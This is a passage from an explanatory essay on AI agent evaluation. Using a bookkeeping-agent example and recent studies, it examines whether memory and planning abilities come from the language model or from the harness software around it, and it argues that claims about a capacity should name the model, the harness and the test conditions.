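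A component called "composition", meaning whatever the model learned from the longer examples, explains the gap between the parts and the whole no better than "long-horizon ability" does if that gap is the only evidence for it. The added components need tests of their own. An engineer could plant wrong balances in the bookkeeping agent's text and count how many it notices, and could test the payment step on ledgers left by the agent's own earlier work. Those rates, together with the original scores, should then predict the share of new jobs the agent finishes. None of these studies made such a prediction before running the whole task, so the reply is plausible for agents' ordinary work, but nobody has yet shown it to be right.

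## Does a capacity belong to the model or to the software around it?

Suppose an engineer changes the bookkeeping agent's harness so that it saves every supplier's latest balance to a file and shows the model the relevant balance before each payment. The agent stops paying old balances, even on runs too long for its context window. It now tracks balances better, although the model's parameters haven't changed.

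Many agents get part of their "memory" and "planning" from the software around the model, called a harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares a minimal harness with Claude Code and OpenCode. The minimal harness gives the model a single command-line tool and doesn't manage its context, while the other two add file tools, long instructions and automatic summaries of older text. Other harnesses search a store of past records, or make the model write a plan before it acts.

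### Human names for software modules

Many of these modules have names from psychology. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers et al., 2023) is a common source. Its framework, CoALA, places the language model at the core of a larger system with memory modules and a repeated decision cycle, in which the agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and executes it. CoALA's long-term memory modules follow the psychologist Endel Tulving's division of human memory into episodic, semantic and procedural types. The table gives each module's contents, based on *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025), with examples for the bookkeeping agent.

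| Module | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Current goals, recent observations and intermediate results | The balance that the ledger has just returned |
| Episodic memory | The agent's past actions | A log of last month's payments |
| Semantic memory | Facts about the world | A file of suppliers' payment terms |
| Procedural memory | Rules that govern the agent's behaviour | An instruction to reread balances before paying |

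*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) objects that CoALA distinguishes semantic from episodic memory but doesn't give them different rules for updating or forgetting. A supplier's payment terms should stay on file until new terms replace them, whereas a user's complaint about yesterday's payment should fade unless it points to a lasting rule. A harness that keeps both in one file and treats them alike separates the two kinds of memory in name only.

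### What a module's name leaves open

An agent can have a memory module and hardly ever use it. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on shopping, programming and research tasks, giving it six memory tools from an earlier system called AgeMem. Its average success rate was 25 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for the untrained model, which could keep notes in ordinary files. But the agent tried its memory tools in only 53 of 261,941 responses during training, and it never stored something, retrieved it and then used it, so the improvement probably came from practice on the tasks. When Luo and colleagues trained the model with ordinary files instead, the success rate was 54 per cent, and late in training the agent chose to store, retrieve and use information in about a fifth of its runs.

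Agents may also benefit from stored notes without using their content. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, gave agents summaries of lessons from earlier tasks. On a set of web tasks, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse without the summaries, but replacing them with irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols made little difference. Comparing only runs with and without the summaries would have suggested that the lessons were useful. Some of the other agents received records of whole earlier runs, and the content of those records did affect their behaviour. Replacing them with records of unrelated tasks substantially lowered success on most tasks.

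A planning module usually leaves the planning to the model. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, point out that popular agent frameworks control only whether the model is asked for a plan, the plan's format and where it goes in the text. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) reports that only 22 to 45 per cent of runs with a common plan-then-act design kept the structure of the declared plan. Conversely, *From Plan to Action* (2026) reports that coding agents went through the standard phases of a repair even without being given a plan.

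### Testing the whole system or isolating the model

Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind, who proposed the list of ten faculties, argue for testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. Developers often don't disclose how a system works, its parts may be hard to separate, and results from the model alone wouldn't represent the system people use. But they admit that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. If a system can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events may measure only its ability to search.

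Researchers who want to find the causes of an agent's performance often use a minimal harness. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) used two simple harnesses that kept a running conversation history but had no planner, summaries or search of stored records. They wanted to separate the effects of the model and a basic harness from those of more elaborate engineering.

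No test isolates the model completely, because software has to pass it text and interpret its replies. In this study, GPT-OSS-120B wrote malformed replies in 41 per cent of its runs, and the harnesses had no way to repair them. The study counts the resulting failures against the model, although another harness might have prevented some of them.

The two positions suit different decisions. A company about to let an agent make payments needs to test the system it will use. An engineer deciding whether to buy a better model or rewrite the harness needs experiments that change one and keep the other fixed.

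### One model in several frameworks

Orogat and colleagues used the same model, GPT-OSS-20B, for most of their memory tests and compared the memory designs that came with several frameworks. One kind of design searches a store of past text, another gives the model recent text again, and a third does both. The table shows some of the scores, out of 100. The last row shows the search-only test repeated with a stronger model.

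| Memory design | Finding facts | Learning within a session | Understanding long texts | Replacing old facts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent text, smallest window | 8 | 1 | 0 | 15 | 6 |
| Recent text, largest window | 34 | 21 | 28 | 0 | 21 |
| Search only | 33 | 11 | 30 | 20 | 24 |
| Search and recent text | 44 | 29 | 20 | 0 | 23 |
| Search only, with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34 | 26 | 47 | 17 | 31 |

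With GPT-OSS-20B, the overall score ranged from 6 to 24 depending on the design. Both of the recent-text rows come from the same framework, so a single setting accounts for most of that range. Searching alone and searching with recent text score about the same overall but differ greatly by task. Searching alone is better for replacing old facts, while the combination is better for learning within a session. A claim that one of them gives the model "a better memory" would have to name the kind of task.

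Orogat and colleagues conclude that a stronger model raises or lowers the scores without changing which design is best. But they tested the stronger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with only one design, so they could not check whether the ranking held. With that design, it scored higher overall than GPT-OSS-20B did with any design. They ran each configuration only once, so small differences are unreliable.

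The planning experiment compared no plan, a free-form plan and the structured plan that the CrewAI framework requires. It used mathematics and common-sense questions, not long jobs. On 100 mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy was 80 per cent without a plan, 76 per cent with a free-form plan and 48 per cent with CrewAI's. The model failed to follow CrewAI's format on 49 per cent of the problems, so someone who saw only its score with CrewAI might have mistaken a formatting problem for poor reasoning. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 always followed the format, and CrewAI's plans lowered their accuracy by at most three percentage points on any of the tests.

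Orogat and colleagues attribute the losses of weaker models mainly to formatting, but formatting can't explain every case. GPT-4.1 never broke the format, yet CrewAI's plans lowered its accuracy on the mathematics problems from 86 to 60 per cent. A free-form plan lowered it only to 84 per cent, so something else about CrewAI's procedure must have interfered.

### How much of the difference comes from the model?

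Ríos-García and colleagues tested three models in their two harnesses, which they call scaffolds, on tasks from eight areas of science, in more than 25,000 runs. The tasks included simulating molecules and identifying unknown substances in a solution. They also gave each model separate questions about knowledge and reasoning, and used item response theory to estimate its abilities. In a statistical model of success on the tasks, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variance, the area and scope of the task for 30.1 per cent, and the harness for 1.5 per cent.

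They conclude that work on scaffolds alone can't fix the agents' failures of scientific reasoning, such as ignoring evidence. But their two harnesses differed mainly in how the model expressed a tool call, so the 1.5 per cent is weak evidence of what a planner or a searchable memory would add. The 41.4 per cent also doesn't establish that a general reasoning faculty was responsible, because with only three models, better reasoning scores may reflect other differences between them. An appendix combines knowledge and reasoning into a component labelled "model identity", which accounts for 45.2 per cent.

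Another of their experiments is stronger evidence that some failures are hard to fix from outside the model. They started agents partway through a task by replaying steps from a successful run. Replaying just one or two steps improved results when the task was to build a machine-learning program. When the task was to work out the structure of a molecule, results improved only when the replay supplied nearly the whole solution.

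Leaderboards include a wider range of harnesses, but for many entries the harness's effect can't be separated from the model's. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. Across all the runs, models accounted for 53 per cent of the variance in ability, harnesses for 38 per cent and particular pairings for 9 per cent. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness. Among 35 runs in which each model was tested in at least two harnesses and each harness with at least two models, the shares were 81, 14 and 5 per cent. The harness's share is still very uncertain (interval 2 to 39 per cent), and developers chose which models and harnesses to combine, so the shares are not causal effects.

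*DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, gives the opposite impression. Moving the model HY4 from one harness to another raised its score by 11.0 points out of 100. Replacing a weaker model with HY4 in a fixed harness raised the score by 5.1 points in one comparison and 6.0 in another.

These results are compatible, because the share of variance attributed to models or harnesses depends on how much those in the sample differ. Suppose three models complete 30, 50 and 70 per cent of jobs on average, and each is tested with the same two harnesses. If the harnesses' success rates differ by 2 percentage points with every model, the harness accounts for 0.4 per cent of the variance. If they differ by 30 points, it accounts for 46 per cent.

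| Study | Models | Harnesses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ríos-García and colleagues | Three, from two developers | Two, both simple | Reasoning ability 41%, harness 1.5% |
| Bulut, runs that can be compared | Ten | Ten | Model 81%, harness 14% |
| *DeltaScience* | Two at a time | Two | Harness 11 points, model 5 to 6 points |
| Orogat and colleagues, memory with GPT-OSS-20B | One | Several memory designs | Scores from 6 to 24 |

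The comparison of frameworks shows that a harness can greatly change a memory score. It can't show that the harness matters more than the model, because the main comparison used the same model throughout. The study of AI scientists can't rule out large gains from kinds of harness it didn't test.

### Changing the stored record

Changing what a memory module stores is a more direct way to find out what the module does. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) gave agents simulated purchasing projects in which some steps had to wait for others. The user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and sometimes mentioned a finished step again without wanting it redone. A run counted as a success only if the agent carried out every step it should have and none that it shouldn't.

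The researchers kept the projects and the model fixed and varied how the agent received a record of the steps. The table gives success rates for Qwen3-235B on projects with ten steps.

| How the record reached the agent | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Only through the conversation | 38% | 80% |
| As an accurate checklist | 55% | 80% |
| As an instruction about the current request | 84% | 88% |
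| As an instruction, with software that refuses wrong actions | 98% | 95% |

Without reasoning, the agent failed almost half the time even when it had an accurate checklist. It did better with a checklist it wrote itself, succeeding 70 per cent of the time, even though nobody checked the entries.

In the last row, the harness did nearly all of the tracking. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a program with no memory that tried to carry out every request would succeed 99 per cent of the time with the same harness. But the ability belonged partly to the agent's own model, which the harness had used to turn the project description into a list of steps and to work out which step each request meant.

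Zhang and colleagues then corrupted the record, for example by marking unfinished steps as done. Success fell from 98 per cent to 72 per cent with an average of about 0.8 errors per run, to 41 per cent with 1.9 errors, and to 6 per cent with 6.5 errors. The record's content affected success, unlike the content of the lesson summaries that could be replaced with nonsense.

The benefit also depended on how the requests were worded. When another model rewrote them, success with the refusing software fell from 100 to 78 per cent on a set of 64 projects, because the software sometimes matched a request to the wrong step. Success with the checklist hardly changed. On a different benchmark, the agent had to recognise from ordinary text that it was time to act. A smaller Qwen model scored 63 per cent there with only the conversation, and 55 per cent when the software determined what was due and enforced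 it.

### Naming the model, the harness and the conditions

A claim about a capacity should therefore name the model, the harness and the test conditions. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench Pro, another software-repair benchmark, in a standard harness and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code. Neither figure measures the model's coding ability apart from the harness. Letting a model write out its steps can also greatly change its score on state-tracking tasks, and a weaker model given instructions for office work can outscore a stronger model without them.

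Changing the harness can change which cases a model succeeds on, even if its overall success rate stays about the same. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes a Qwen model that had similar success rates in two harnesses but different results on 134 of 570 cases, succeeding on 75 only in one harness and on 59 only in the other. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since the researchers ran each case only three times in each harness, but a company that depends on particular cases would need to check them again after changing harnesses.

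For the bookkeeping agent, a useful claim might be that this model, in version 3 of this harness, paid the current balance in 98 of 100 runs with up to 40 suppliers. The claim should include the conditions of those runs, in which the credit tool reported each new balance and users gave suppliers' names exactly as they appeared in the ledger. The result might no longer hold if the developer updates the model, the engineer shortens the tool's replies or users start abbreviating the names.

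If errors appear after both the model and the harness have changed, the engineer can run each model, old and new, in each harness on the same jobs. Suppose only the new model in the new harness pays wrong amounts. The fault then lies in how those two work together. The new harness might, for example, put balances in a format that only the old model reads correctly. The engineer could fix the payments by changing either the format or the model, but neither fix would show that the capacity had belonged to the changed part alone.
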